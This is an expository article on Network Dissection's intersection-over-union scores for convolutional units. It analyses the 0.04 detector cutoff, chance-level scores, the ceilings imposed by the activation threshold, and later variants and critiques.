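# Low intersection-over-union scores in Network Dissection: what they say about a convolutional unit and its concept label

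## How a unit receives a concept label and an overlap score

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for labeling the internal parts, or units, of image-recognition networks. Across many images, the method compares the regions where a unit responds most strongly with the regions labeled with each concept, such as "dog" or "brick". The unit's label is the concept with the highest overlap, measured by intersection over union (IoU), which runs from 0 for regions with no shared pixels to 1 for identical regions. The method counts a unit as a detector of its concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and even the best published matches score only about 0.3.

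A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers, each with a set of small learned filters. A filter slides over the output of the layer below and produces one number, its activation, at each position. A unit is one such filter, and its activation map is the grid of numbers it produces. In VGG-16, a 2014 network with 13 convolutional layers, each of the last few layers has 512 units, and each unit turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 values. Each grid position therefore corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, but a much larger area of the image, called the receptive field, can influence its value.

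A network is trained only to give correct final answers, so what its intermediate units respond to is a by-product of training. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Some of the scene names relate to aviation (airfield, hangar, runway), but none of them is "airplane", and photographs of these scenes do not always contain one. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer still responds to airplanes. If many units behave like this, a researcher can begin to explain how the network recognises an airfield in terms that a person would also use.

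Before 2017, the usual way to label a unit was to look at the images that activated it most and write down what they had in common. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) objects that human judgement does not scale to networks as large as ResNet, which can have about two thousand units in a single layer. Inspecting images also doesn't measure how well a label fits. Network Dissection does this by scoring one unit against one concept at a time. The group expected many concepts to align with combinations of units, but tested single units to learn how neatly a network separates concepts. A layer can therefore hold plenty of information about dogs even if none of its units scores well on "dog".

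### The 2017 procedure

The concepts come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset that the group assembled from five existing collections of annotated images. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The original paper and *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, both give these totals and list 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because a word like "skyscraper" can name both an object and a scene.) Most examples of objects, parts and materials are outlined to the pixel. Scene and texture labels cover the whole image, and software gave every pixel one of the eleven colour names. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", as "leg" and as "black". Coverage is very uneven, with an average of 38 images for a scene label and 59,250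 for a colour. *CE-FAM* (2025), a paper on concept-based explanation, still describes Broden as widely used.

For a given unit, the scoring then goes like this.

1. Run every Broden image through the trained network and record the unit's activation at every grid position. The network needs no retraining.
2. Find the activation threshold: the level that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images. On a 14 by 14 grid, Broden yields about 12.4 million positions, so about 62,000 of them pass, or roughly one per image. They do not spread out evenly, of course. A unit that responds to trains may pass at dozens of positions in one photograph and at none in the next hundred.
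3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between grid points with weighted averages of the nearest values.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's active region. From here on it makes no difference whether the unit cleared the threshold narrowly or by a factor of ten.
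5. For every concept, count the pixels that lie in both the active region and the concept mask (the pixels annotated with that concept), and count the pixels that lie in at least one of them. Add up each count over the images and divide the first total by the second.
6. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector of that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

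Each unit gets its own threshold, so a unit whose activations happen to be large numbers gains nothing by it.

The sums in step 5 cover only images with at least one label of the same category as the concept. Texture labels, for example, come from only one of the five collections. Without this restriction, a unit that responds to stripes would be marked wrong for every striped shirt in street photographs that nobody had annotated for texture. The restriction applies to whole categories, not single concepts, so if annotators labeled some objects in an image but skipped the dog, the dog still counts as absent. A unit's "object" and "texture" scores are therefore computed from different sets of images.

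Step 6 always produces a name, because some concept always scores highest. One example is the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older and smaller network, here trained on scenes. The project's results page for this layer, *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, lists a best label for all 256 units. Unit 74 is labeled "car", with a score of 0.19, the highest in the layer. Unit 125 is labeled "wood", with a score of 0.01. The method accepts labels only for the 99 units that score at least 0.04, which count as detectors. Most of the others score between 0.01 and 0.03.

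### What the score is made of

Four quantities make the IoU easier to interpret. All four refer to the scored pixels, which are the pixels of the images that the same-category restriction includes.

- The active share, q, is the fraction of scored pixels that lie in the unit's active region. It is usually somewhere near 0.5%, but not exactly, since the threshold applies to grid positions before enlargement and to all images, including those that a given category leaves out.
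- The concept share, f, is the fraction of scored pixels that carry the concept label.
- Precision, p, is the fraction of the active region that carries the label.
- Recall, r, is the fraction of the concept mask that the active region covers.

Write A for the number of active pixels, C for the number of concept pixels and I for the number of pixels in both. Adding A and C counts the shared pixels twice, so the union has A + C − I pixels, and

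IoU = I / (A + C − I).

Precision is I/A and recall is I/C. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by I gives

IoU = 1 / (1/p + 1/r − 1).

Dividing by the total number of scored pixels instead, and using the fact that the shared pixels make up a fraction pq of that total, gives

IoU = pq / (q + f − pq).

The first identity shows that low precision and low recall reduce the IoU in the same way, and that the IoU cannot exceed the lower of the two. The second includes the sizes of the two regions, which are unrelated to how accurately the unit locates the concept.

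In an invented case with 10,000 scored pixels, the concept "dog" covers 200 pixels, the unit is active on 50, and 40 of those 50 fall on dogs. Then q = 0.005, f = 0.02, p = 40/50 = 0.8 and r = 40/200 = 0.2. The union has 50 + 200 − 40 = 210 pixels, so the IoU is 40/210, or 0.19. Both identities give the same value, as 1/(1.25 + 5 − 1) and as 0.004/(0.025 − 0.004). This unit would tie with the best one in the AlexNet layer, although it misses four-fifths of the dog pixels. The unit and the annotation agree on 98.3% of all pixels, but most of those are neither active nor dog, and the IoU excludes them.

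Network Dissection adds up the intersection and union pixels over the whole dataset before dividing, so large masks affect the score more than small ones. For example, if a dog fills 1,000 pixels in one image and the unit marks 500 of them, and a dog fills 20 pixels in a second image and the unit marks none, the average of the two per-image scores is 0.25, but the dataset-wide score is 500/1,020, or 0.49. If the unit also marks 500 pixels in a third image with no dog, the dataset-wide score drops to 0.33.

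An IoU of 0.30 is about as high as published matches get. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, takes it to mean that concept regions and unit activations "match only to 30%". The overlap is 30% of the union, but it does not follow that the unit is right 30% of the time. If precision and recall are equal, an IoU of 0.30 puts both at 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, so nearly half of the active region is on the concept and the region covers nearly half of the concept. Precision of 0.90 with recall of 0.31, or the reverse, gives the same score. Precision and recall divide the same overlap by the size of the active region and the size of the concept mask respectively, so they can be equal only when the two are the same size. Even so, 0.46 is not a strong result, and Freiesleben's separate complaint that a cutoff of 0.04 is surprisingly low does not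 depend on how one reads the 0.30.

Precision alone does not distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad, even if it is closer to what people mean by "right". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example in which six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires on the first three. The correct label is "pet". But "animal" also has perfect precision, since everything the unit fires on is an animal, and "dog" has perfect recall, since the unit fires on every dog. Only IoU gives all three labels different scores, with 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". (The paper uses the names precision and recall the other way round, because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.) The paper also tests 18 metrics for whether the score falls when a label becomes too narrow or too broad,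 and IoU is one of the five that pass.

### The 2020 version

Bau and Zhu's 2020 paper kept the basic method but changed most of the settings. The threshold became the level that a unit exceeds at 1% of positions, measured after enlargement, which roughly doubles the active region. The paper replaced human annotations with masks from a segmentation network, a model trained to outline objects, parts and materials, and expanded the vocabulary to 1,825 concepts. Because this network can label any image, the new formula uses all the held-out validation images, without the same-category restriction. The minimum IoU stayed at 0.04. The script *dissect_all.sh* in the project's code repository applies this cutoff and the 0.01 threshold to VGG-16, ResNet-152 and AlexNet. Scores from 2017 and 2020 are therefore not quite on the same scale, even though the cutoff is the same.

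Under either version, the accepted units make very poor segmentation models. In the AlexNet layer, only 17 of the 99 detectors reach 0.10. The project page for the 2017 paper by Bau, Zhou and colleagues shows thirty units from larger networks, presumably among the better ones, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. The slides for their conference talk (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) include one unit at 0.327. The segmentation network behind the 2020 masks averages 0.234 on objects, 0.288 on parts and 0.542 on materials, a smaller lead than one might expect. However, these averages cover whole vocabularies, including rare and difficult classes, whereas a unit's score is for the one concept it matches best.

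The airplane unit has an IoU of 0.09 with the airplane masks, which is more than twice the cutoff but far too low for a good outline of an airplane. Yet in the 2020 study, a single threshold on the unit's peak activation in each image was enough to distinguish airliners and warplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs. The balanced accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

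## Where the 0.04 cutoff comes from and what passing it shows

The airplane unit, with an IoU of 0.09, counts as a detector only because the cutoff is 0.04. The papers that introduced Network Dissection do not explain this cutoff or estimate the IoU an irrelevant unit would get. Bau and colleagues mention the cutoff briefly as the value they use for their comparisons, and Zhou and colleagues give it in parentheses in their longer account.

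Both papers defend the 0.04 cutoff by arguing that a different one would change how many units count as detectors in every network but leave the networks in the same order. The 2017 paper by Bau and colleagues orders them ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, AlexNet by "unique detectors", the number of distinct concepts with at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. Neither paper shows the counts at other cutoffs, so readers can't check from the papers that the order stays the same.

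If the order is stable, that supports comparisons between networks. Suppose 0.04 is too lenient, and a third of the units that pass don't deserve their labels. If that fraction is about the same in ResNet and AlexNet, both counts are too high but ResNet still comes first. Similar fractions are more plausible because Network Dissection uses the same images and masks for every network and sets each unit's threshold so that 0.5% of positions exceed it. But the order of the networks doesn't show whether any particular unit deserves its label.

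A small change in the cutoff can noticeably change how many units pass. *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, from the MIT CSAIL laboratory that developed the method, lists every unit in the fourth convolutional layer of an AlexNet very early in training. Of the 384 units, 48 have scores that round to 0.04, of which 19 pass and 29 just miss. A cutoff of 0.035 would therefore accept 195 units instead of 166, and a cutoff of 0.045 would accept only 147.

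The ranking of the networks also depends on what one counts. Zhou and colleagues add DenseNet, which ranks between ResNet and VGG. When they divide each count by the number of units in the layer, VGG ranks first. They concede that counting distinct concepts may favour large networks, and ResNet's last layer has about four times as many units as VGG's.

The cutoff is not calibrated to human ratings either. In the 2017 paper, raters found 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer interpretable, and accepted Network Dissection's labels for 71% of these, or about 138 units. On the project's results page, only 99 units in an AlexNet's last convolutional layer pass the cutoff. If the two networks are comparable, raters must have accepted a good number of labels that score below 0.04.

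### Later uses of the number

Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) also used the 0.04 cutoff, in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, for networks trained on chest X-rays. Their vocabulary has 14 concepts, including diseases, parts of the lung and medical apparatus. They state that the cutoff affects the number of detectors and that they are interested in the difference between models. In one comparison, a network trained with extra weight on rare diseases had 100 detectors, and the same network without the extra weight had 65, although the weighting did not improve its diagnoses.

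Their score differs slightly from the original, however. They sum only over images that contain the concept, while Bau and colleagues sum over all images with labels of the same category. Firing in images without the disease therefore doesn't lower a unit's score.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show an enlarged heart, each marked by a box of 100 pixels. A unit fires on 5 pixels of the heart in every X-ray, healthy or not. Over the 100 images with a box, its IoU is 500/10,000, or 0.05, so it passes as a detector of enlarged hearts. Over all 1,000 images, the union grows by 4,500 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.034, and the unit fails. In one of the networks that Khakzar and colleagues trained only to separate healthy from unhealthy X-rays, most detectors had heart-related labels. When the IoU is computed only over images with a box, one can't tell whether those units respond to enlarged hearts or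 to any heart.

Other papers use the cutoff to judge individual units, which the stable ordering does not justify. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) split the explanation of a prediction into separate concepts and used the cutoff to assign concepts to filters. If a filter passes with a wrong label, the explanation names the wrong concept. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) was more cautious. It took units that had passed the cutoff and tested how well they classified whole images. For each unit it measured the hit rate, which is the share of images of a class that push the unit above a threshold, and the false-alarm rate, which is the same share for all other images.

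### What an unrelated unit would score

The identities from the previous section are enough to work out a chance level, which neither original paper does. If a unit has nothing to do with a concept, the concept is as common inside the unit's active region as anywhere else, so precision p equals the concept share f. Putting p = f into IoU = pq / (q + f − pq) gives

chance IoU = qf / (q + f − qf).

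With an active share q of 0.5%, a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels gives a chance score of 0.0025, and one that covers 5% gives 0.0046. The chance score can't exceed q, or 0.005, even if the concept covers every pixel, so a score of 0.04 is at least eight times chance. In the 2020 version, where q is about 1%, it is at least four times chance.

The factor of eight assumes that q is 0.5% of the scored pixels, but the same-category restriction can make that false. Broden has 47 texture labels with an average of 140 images each, so at most 6,580 of its 63,305 images, about a tenth, count toward texture scores. A unit that fires only in those images, perhaps because they are full of sharp repeated edges, would be active in about 4.8% of the scored pixels rather than 0.5%. Even if it did not distinguish one texture from another, its expected score for an average texture would be 0.015, so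 0.04 would be less than three times chance.

### How precise a passing unit has to be

The same identity gives the precision that a unit needs. Setting the IoU to 0.04 and solving for p gives

p = (0.04 / 1.04) × (1 + f/q).

The table applies this with q at 0.5%.

| Concept share f | IoU of an unrelated unit | Precision needed for an IoU of 0.04 | Recall at that precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 4.6% | 23% |
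| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 0.0040 | 19% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 0.0046 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.0048 | 81% | 4.0% |

So the cutoff is much stricter for concepts that cover more of the image. If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit passes when just 8% of its active region lies on the concept. If the concept covers 5%, the unit needs 42%. Above 12.5%, a unit fails even if its whole active region lies on the concept, because the highest score it can get is below 0.04.

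This gap is smaller when precision is compared with chance. An unrelated unit has a precision of 0.5% for the smaller concept and 5% for the larger one, so passing the cutoff requires about 15 times chance precision for the smaller concept and 8.5 times for the larger. Both are good evidence of some association between unit and concept. But if 92% of the active region is outside the concept, the label describes a small part of what the unit does, and calling the unit a "lamp detector" without further checks would be misleading.

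The 2020 version sets q at 1%, which lowers the required precision from 7.7% to 5.8% for the smaller concept and from 42% to 23% for the larger one. A unit can therefore pass in 2020 with a precision that would have been too low in 2017.

The unevenness matters less for comparisons between networks, because a given concept has the same share of the pixels whichever network is tested. The cutoff is therefore roughly as strict for a bus unit in ResNet as for one in VGG, but not for a bus unit and a sky unit in the same network.

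### Choosing the best of 1,197 labels

The chance formula applies to one unit and one concept chosen in advance. Network Dissection scores each unit against 1,197 concepts and keeps the highest score, so a high score is more likely to arise by chance.

Suppose that each concept has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing 0.04 by accident for an unrelated unit. With 1,197 independent concepts, the unit would get at least one passing label 70% of the time. With the 14 concepts of the X-ray study, it would get one 1.4% of the time. If the chance per concept were 1 in 100,000, the unit would get a passing label from the full vocabulary 1.2% of the time, which is about three units in a layer of 256. Real concepts such as "car" and "road" tend to appear in the same images, so they are not independent, and these percentages are too high for a given chance per concept. The true chance per concept is unknown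 and depends on how clumped the active region is. An accidental match is much more likely when 62,000 active positions fall in a few hundred images than when they are spread over the whole dataset.

Units and concepts can favour the same positions in an image, which is probably a bigger danger than pure coincidence. Say that "ceiling" covers 2% of all pixels but 20% of those along the upper edge. A unit that fires along the upper edge whatever the image shows then has a precision of 20%. The minimum in the table is 19%, so this unit passes as a ceiling detector.

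A proper null test would break the link between what an image shows and where the unit fires, while keeping everything else the same.

1. Keep the unit's active regions and the concept masks as they are.
2. Pair each image's active region with the masks of another, randomly chosen image that has labels of the same category.
3. Recompute the IoU for every concept and record only the highest.
4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times, and accept the unit's real label only if its score beats 99% of the recorded ones.

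The upper-edge unit would fail, since it would score just as well on shuffled images. The test also accounts for clumping and for the choice among 1,197 labels. At the 99% level, two or three unrelated units out of 256 would still pass, so a researcher who wants to trust every label in a layer needs a stricter level.

Even this test would not show whether the unit responds to the concept or to something that accompanies it. A unit that responds to green would pass the test for "grass", because grass is green. Telling these apart requires comparing the unit with detectors that pick up simple colours and patterns but have not learned much about objects.

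Of the 166 units that pass in the early AlexNet list, 42 have the label "grass", 37 "banded" (a texture) and 20 "sky". The highest score is 0.15, well above that of the airplane unit in the fully trained VGG-16. MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* shows the last convolutional layer early in training, where grass and sky are again prominent. Late in training, in *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, only slightly more units pass, but the number of concepts has more than doubled. About a third of the units therefore pass the cutoff before the network has learned most of its concepts. The variety of labels is a better measure of what training has achieved, which is a good reason for the group to count distinct concepts rather than units.

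### Rotating the units

One experiment in the 2017 paper comes close to a null test, although its purpose was different. Earlier research had found random mixtures of units just as interpretable as the units themselves, which would make naming single units arbitrary. Bau and colleagues tested that finding on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes.

At each grid position, the layer's 256 units produce 256 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. The group rotated these axes randomly, so that each new "unit" was a weighted mixture of all 256 old ones, and scored the mixtures exactly as before. A rotation loses no information, since a later layer can reverse it. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn to use the rotated version. With the final layers retrained from scratch, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9%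 without it.

The full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the angle. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on Places365, a collection of scene images, and on one trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors. The Places365 network lost more, which the researchers attributed to its having more detectors at the start.

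This baseline is more realistic than the chance formula because the mixtures go through the same coarse grid and masks as the units, and each keeps its best label out of 1,197. Random mixtures do pass the 0.04 cutoff, but for a fifth as many concepts as the units. The cutoff is therefore not so low that any direction in the layer does as well as a unit.

That fifth comes from counting distinct concepts, so it isn't an error rate for single units. Twenty mixtures labeled "grass" add only one to the total. A mixture that passes also may not be a false alarm, since it combines trained units, and some of them do respond to grass.

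Zhou and colleagues also compare the best single unit with the best mixture for five concepts. For most of them, the single unit has a higher IoU and more convincing top images (the images that activate it most). The exception is "head", where the mixture's top images look highly consistent but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than the unit's. This can happen because IoU includes everything above the threshold and every head the mixture misses, not just the few top images. So when a unit scores low but its top images all show heads, the images alone are no reason to dismiss the score.

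The 80% drop does not occur in every convolutional network. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the experiment with the same cutoff on three networks trained on ImageNet. In a standard ResNet-50, rotation again reduced the share of units that pass. When they removed the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, from the outputs of the network's main blocks and retrained it, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no ReLU at that point, rotation increased the number of passing units. Even before rotation, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer units that matched a concept.

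The suggested explanation is that a ReLU acts on each unit separately. Swapping units or multiplying them by positive factors gives the same result before or after the ReLU, but most rotations do not. This makes the directions of individual units special for the network. Without the ReLU, the next layer can undo any rotation, so training is less likely to align concepts with single units. A unit in such a layer that passes the 0.04 cutoff may still respond to its concept, but it is no more remarkable than a random mixture of units that also passes.

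### Freiesleben's criticism of the scores

Freiesleben objects that Bau and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.04 without explaining why, and that even their best scores are unimpressive. The first objection is correct. The chance calculation and the rotation experiment show that 0.04 is a reasonable cutoff when looking for an association, but they would support 0.03 or 0.05 equally well.

Much of the second point also holds. Typical scores are far below the published highlights. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the mean best score is 0.059. Freiesleben adds that only about a quarter of the concepts have a matching unit in ResNet, while up to 37 units share the label "airplane". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each concept has its own unit. He also notes that only a small fraction of units pass "even" in ResNet, which he calls the most interpretable network by the group's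 own account. This point is weaker than it sounds, because ResNet leads in the number of distinct concepts, but VGG leads when that number is divided by the size of the layer.

Freiesleben interprets the numbers less accurately. His phrase "match only to 30%" misreads an IoU of 0.30 and leaves out how far that score is above chance. The score is at least 60 times what an unrelated unit with an active share of 0.5% would get. He compares it only with a perfect outline, but it is more impressive when compared with chance.

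He also describes units at the cutoff as highlighting the same regions as people "in 4% of cases", but IoU measures the overlap in pixels, not the share of cases. Suppose a set has 100 images, each with a dog of 1,000 pixels. One unit marks 40 pixels on every dog and nothing else. Its IoU is 4,000/100,000, or 0.04, although it responds to the dog in all 100 images. A second unit marks every pixel of 4 dogs and nothing in the other 96 images. Its IoU is also 0.04, but "4% of cases" is a fair description only of this second unit.

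The correction does not make the cutoff a reliable test of single units. A third unit could reach 0.04 with most of its active region on cats and sofas, and the score alone would not distinguish it from the other two. Freiesleben also requires that removing a unit impair what the network does with the concept, which no overlap score can measure.

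## How the activation threshold limits the score

Network Dissection gives every unit an active region of roughly the same size, about 0.5% of the scored pixels. Concepts vary widely in size, and regions of different sizes can't match exactly, so even a unit that locates a large concept perfectly gets a low score.

How low follows from the identity IoU = pq / (q + f − pq), in which pq is the overlap. The IoU grows with the overlap, which can't be larger than the smaller of the two regions. In the best case, pq = min(q, f). The denominator then equals the larger share, and

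score ceiling = min(q, f) / max(q, f).

A unit reaches the ceiling if its activation is higher on every pixel of the concept than on any other pixel. If the concept is larger than such a unit's active region, the whole region lies on the concept but covers only part of it. If the concept is smaller, the region covers all of it and some other pixels too. For a concept that fills 5% of the pixels, the ceiling is 0.005/0.05, or 0.10.

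| Concept share f | Ceiling with q at 0.5% | Ceiling with q at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

To score above 0.04, the share of pixels where the unit is active and the share the concept fills must be within a factor of 25 of each other. If the unit is active on a share q of the pixels, the concept must therefore fill between q/25 and 25q. That range is 0.02% to 12.5% at the original threshold and 0.04% to 25% at the 1% threshold of the 2020 version. Doubling the active share thus admits larger concepts and excludes some small ones.

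Colours are close to the upper limit. Every Broden pixel has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9.1% of the pixels on average, and a colour of that size can score at most 0.055. The highest published scores must come from fairly small concepts, since a score of 0.327 is possible only if the concept fills between 0.16% and 1.5% of the pixels.

The same score can also mean very different things for two concepts. Suppose one unit scores 0.08 on a concept that fills 5% of the pixels, and another scores 0.08 on a concept that fills 0.5%. The first unit has reached 80% of its maximum possible score, and 81% of its active region lies on the concept. The second has reached 8% of its maximum, and 15% of its active region lies on the concept.

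### When the active share is not 0.5%

These figures take q to be 0.5%. If the active share on the scored images differs from that, the ceiling moves with it.

The same-category restriction can raise or lower the ceiling. If a unit fires mostly in images that have no texture labels, its active share on the texture images might be only 0.05%. An average texture covers about 2.1% of those images, so the unit's ceiling for that texture is 0.02, too low for it to count as a detector. The unit from the previous section that fires only in texture images has an active share of 4.8% there, which raises its ceiling for the same texture from 0.23 to 0.44.

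The 2017 threshold is set before the activation map is enlarged, so a grid position that passes can produce more or fewer pixels than its own 16-by-16 block. If a single position passes and all its neighbours are at zero, bilinear interpolation makes the activation fall in every direction from that point, and only the pixels still above the threshold count.

- If the peak is 1.25 times the threshold, 22 pixels count.
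- If it is twice the threshold, 157 pixels count.
- If it is three times the threshold, 308 pixels count, more than the 256 in the block.

A unit with many isolated, weak peaks therefore has an active share well below 0.5%. The 2020 version avoids this by setting the threshold on the enlarged maps.

A unit's precision p and recall r are enough to calculate its ceiling, even if the active region's share q and the concept mask's share f are unknown. The overlap equals both pq and rf, so f/q = p/r. Since the ceiling is the smaller share divided by the larger, it is also the smaller of precision and recall divided by the larger.

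### Most units fall well short of the ceiling

The same relation shows whether the ceiling is limiting a score. A unit at its ceiling has 100% precision or 100% recall. If both are low, the size mismatch is not the main problem, though a better-matched threshold might still help.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, give the averages needed to check this. They ran Network Dissection on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and report a mean IoU of 0.05, a mean precision of 14% (which they call "activation coverage") and a mean recall of 15% ("detection accuracy"). With those means, at most 14% of the units can have a precision of 100%, and at most 15% can have a recall of 100%. At least 71% of the units therefore have neither and fall short of their ceilings, and the true share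 is probably much higher.

The ceiling still matters because the averages describe each unit's highest-scoring label, and concepts with low ceilings rarely score highest. A unit may respond quite reliably to a large concept and still be labeled with a smaller one, because the smaller one can score higher.

### Why a tight threshold favours narrow labels

Suppose a unit responds to all animals, which fill 5% of the pixels, and its active region, which covers 0.5% of the pixels, lies entirely on animals. Dogs fill 1% of the pixels but make up 40% of the active region, because they excite the unit a little more than other animals do. For "dog", the overlap is 0.2% of the pixels and the union is 0.5 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.3%, so the IoU is 0.154. For "animal", the overlap is 0.5% and the union is 5%, so the IoU is 0.10, the highest the activation threshold allows for that concept. Network Dissection labels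 the unit a dog detector because "dog" has the higher IoU.

Even a much weaker preference would do. Write F for the share of the broad concept, f for the share of the narrow one and p for the precision on the narrow one. If both concepts are larger than the active region and the region lies entirely on the broad one, the narrow label wins when

p > (q + f) / (q + F).

In this example, the narrow label needs 0.015/0.055, or 27%, of the active region to be on dogs. Dogs make up 20% of all animal pixels, so a unit with no preference among animals would have 20% of its active region on dogs. Seven extra percentage points are therefore enough to change the label. The narrow label needs 33% at a threshold of 1%, and only 22% at 0.1%. As the threshold gets tighter, the requirement approaches 20%, so even a slight preference for dogs decides the label.

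A looser threshold corrects the error in this case. With an active share of 5%, the region covers exactly the animal pixels, so "animal" scores 1 and "dog" scores 0.20. But 5% is the right setting only because animals fill 5% of the pixels. At the same setting, a perfect detector of a concept that fills 0.1% of the pixels could score at most 0.02.

The bias towards narrow labels appears when the threshold discards most of what the unit responds to and the method then compares the remainder with complete concept masks. IoU itself does not have this bias. In the pet example from the first section, "pet" beat "dog" because the unit counted as active on every pet.

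### The 2018 threshold sweep

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the threshold matters by relabeling the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, using thresholds that let through between 0.25% and 4% of positions. The method found fewer objects when less than 0.5% of positions passed, and more units received labels for colours, textures and large regions when more than 0.5% passed.

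The formula predicts the loss of objects at tight thresholds. If an object fills 2% of the pixels and a unit has a precision of 30% on it, the unit scores 0.064 with an active share of 0.5% and passes. With an active share of 0.25% and the same precision, it scores 0.034 and fails.

Zhou and colleagues show how the threshold changes the labels of two units. At tight thresholds, one is most selective for paintings and the other for horses. At loose thresholds, the best label for both is the colour brown. The researchers conclude that both units are generally sensitive to brown, and that a tight threshold reveals each unit's more specific preference. They kept the 0.5% threshold to see this fine-grained selectivity.

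The researchers say the looser label, "brown", reflects something real about the unit, and a calculation with invented shares supports them. Let paintings fill 0.5% of the pixels and brown 10%. At the 0.5% threshold, the highest possible score is 1 for "painting" and 0.05 for "brown", so "brown" is very unlikely to win. At the 4% threshold, the limits are 0.125 and 0.40, which favours "brown", but its larger area alone doesn't make it win. If the active region covers every painting, "brown" scores higher only when more than about 39% of the region is brown, roughly four times the share expected for a unit indifferent to colour.

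"Painting" describes what excites the unit most, and "brown" describes what it responds to over a wider range, so neither label is simply a mistake. The tight threshold is reasonable for finding what excites the unit most. It is riskier if the label is supposed to cover everything the unit responds to, as the animal unit shows.

La Rosa and colleagues found the same shift in ResNet-18. When they widened the range for 100 units from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, colours became more common as labels and objects less common. They argue that size alone can't explain this, and offer two reasons.

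Their comparison of areas is unconvincing. They point out that colours and objects have similar average segmentation areas, yet the frequencies of colours and objects move in opposite directions. But the ceiling depends on a concept's share of the whole dataset, not on its size in the images that contain it. In Broden, the average colour appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object. If the areas are averages over only the images where the concept appears, the average colour has a far larger share of the dataset than the average object.

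Their other comparison is better because it uses ranges of equal size, which have the same score ceilings. They labeled ranges from the bottom of the activations as well as the top, and the bottom ranges gave a different mix of categories from the top ones. The difference must therefore come from where in the images the unit reaches those levels.

### A separate threshold for each unit and concept

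If a single active share can't suit every concept, the threshold can be chosen separately for each pair of unit and concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did this in *GAN Dissection* for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images instead of classifying them. They compared each unit's activation map with the objects that a segmentation network found in the generated image.

For a given threshold, the unit is either active or inactive at each pixel, and the concept is either present or absent. Mutual information measures how much knowing one of these properties reduces the uncertainty about the other, and joint entropy measures the total uncertainty about both. The information quality ratio is mutual information divided by joint entropy, so it is 0 if the properties are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The researchers chose the threshold with the highest ratio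 on a separate validation set, to avoid fitting the threshold to the images on which they computed the IoU.

This rule removes the ceiling because it lets a flawless detector reach an IoU of 1, whatever the size of the concept. If the concept fills 5% of the pixels, for example, an active share of 0.5% gives a ratio of only 0.07, while an active share of 5% gives a ratio of 1. The rule therefore sets the active share at 5%, where the IoU is also 1.

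The paper's best examples are a unit that matches tables in generated dining rooms, with an IoU of 0.34, and one that matches sofas in generated living rooms, with an IoU of 0.29. If tables fill 10% of a dining-room image, the table unit's active region must cover at least 3.4% of the pixels to reach 0.34. If the region covered only 0.5%, the unit could score no more than 0.05. Still, 0.34 is hardly higher than the best scores under the fixed threshold. The networks and images differ too much for a direct comparison, but a well-chosen threshold doesn't bring scores close to 1.

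The flexible threshold also makes high scores easier to get by chance. With q fixed at 0.5%, an unrelated unit can't score above 0.005. If q can take any value, the unit's score can approach f, the share of pixels the concept fills. *GAN Dissection* requires an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 75%, which rules out a unit that marks nearly the whole image. But if a concept fills 10% of the pixels and an unrelated unit is active on 18.7% of all pixels, the IoU is 0.07 and the accuracy is just over 75%, so the unit meets both conditions. Passing the 0.05 cutoff in *GAN Dissection* is therefore weaker evidence than passing the 0.04 cutoff in Network Dissection, at least for large concepts.

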